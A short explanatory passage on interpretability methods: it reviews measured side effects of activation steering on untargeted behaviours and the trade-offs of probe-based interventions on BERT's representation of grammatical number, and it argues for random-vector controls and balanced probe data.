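Measured side effects suggest that this is a practical problem. *SteeringSafety* (2025) examined 990 changes in behaviours that the steering was not meant to affect, across three models and five methods. It found that 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were larger, and accounted for 84% of the total squared size. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) represents side effects as a matrix of how steering each behaviour changes 67 behaviours.

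*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated measures, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. Overlap between concepts explains this better than general damage does, although some of steering's side effects could still come from disturbing the network in any direction.

Interventions based on probes have a similar trade-off. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tried to change whether the language model BERT represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, without changing how it represents a nearby noun. No method did both well at every layer. Switching the subject between singular and plural was more reliable than erasing that information.

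Canby and colleagues checked the edits with a second set of probes, trained on sentences in which the grammatical number of one noun was unrelated to that of the other. Otherwise, these probes might have mixed the two properties. Researchers who intervene on one of two correlated concepts therefore still need balanced data to tell what they changed.

If adding a vector reliably changes the network's output and adding random vectors of the same length doesn't, we know that the output depends on something along that vector's direction. A partial coefficient can't establish this dependence. The intervention still doesn't tell us which concept the vector represents.
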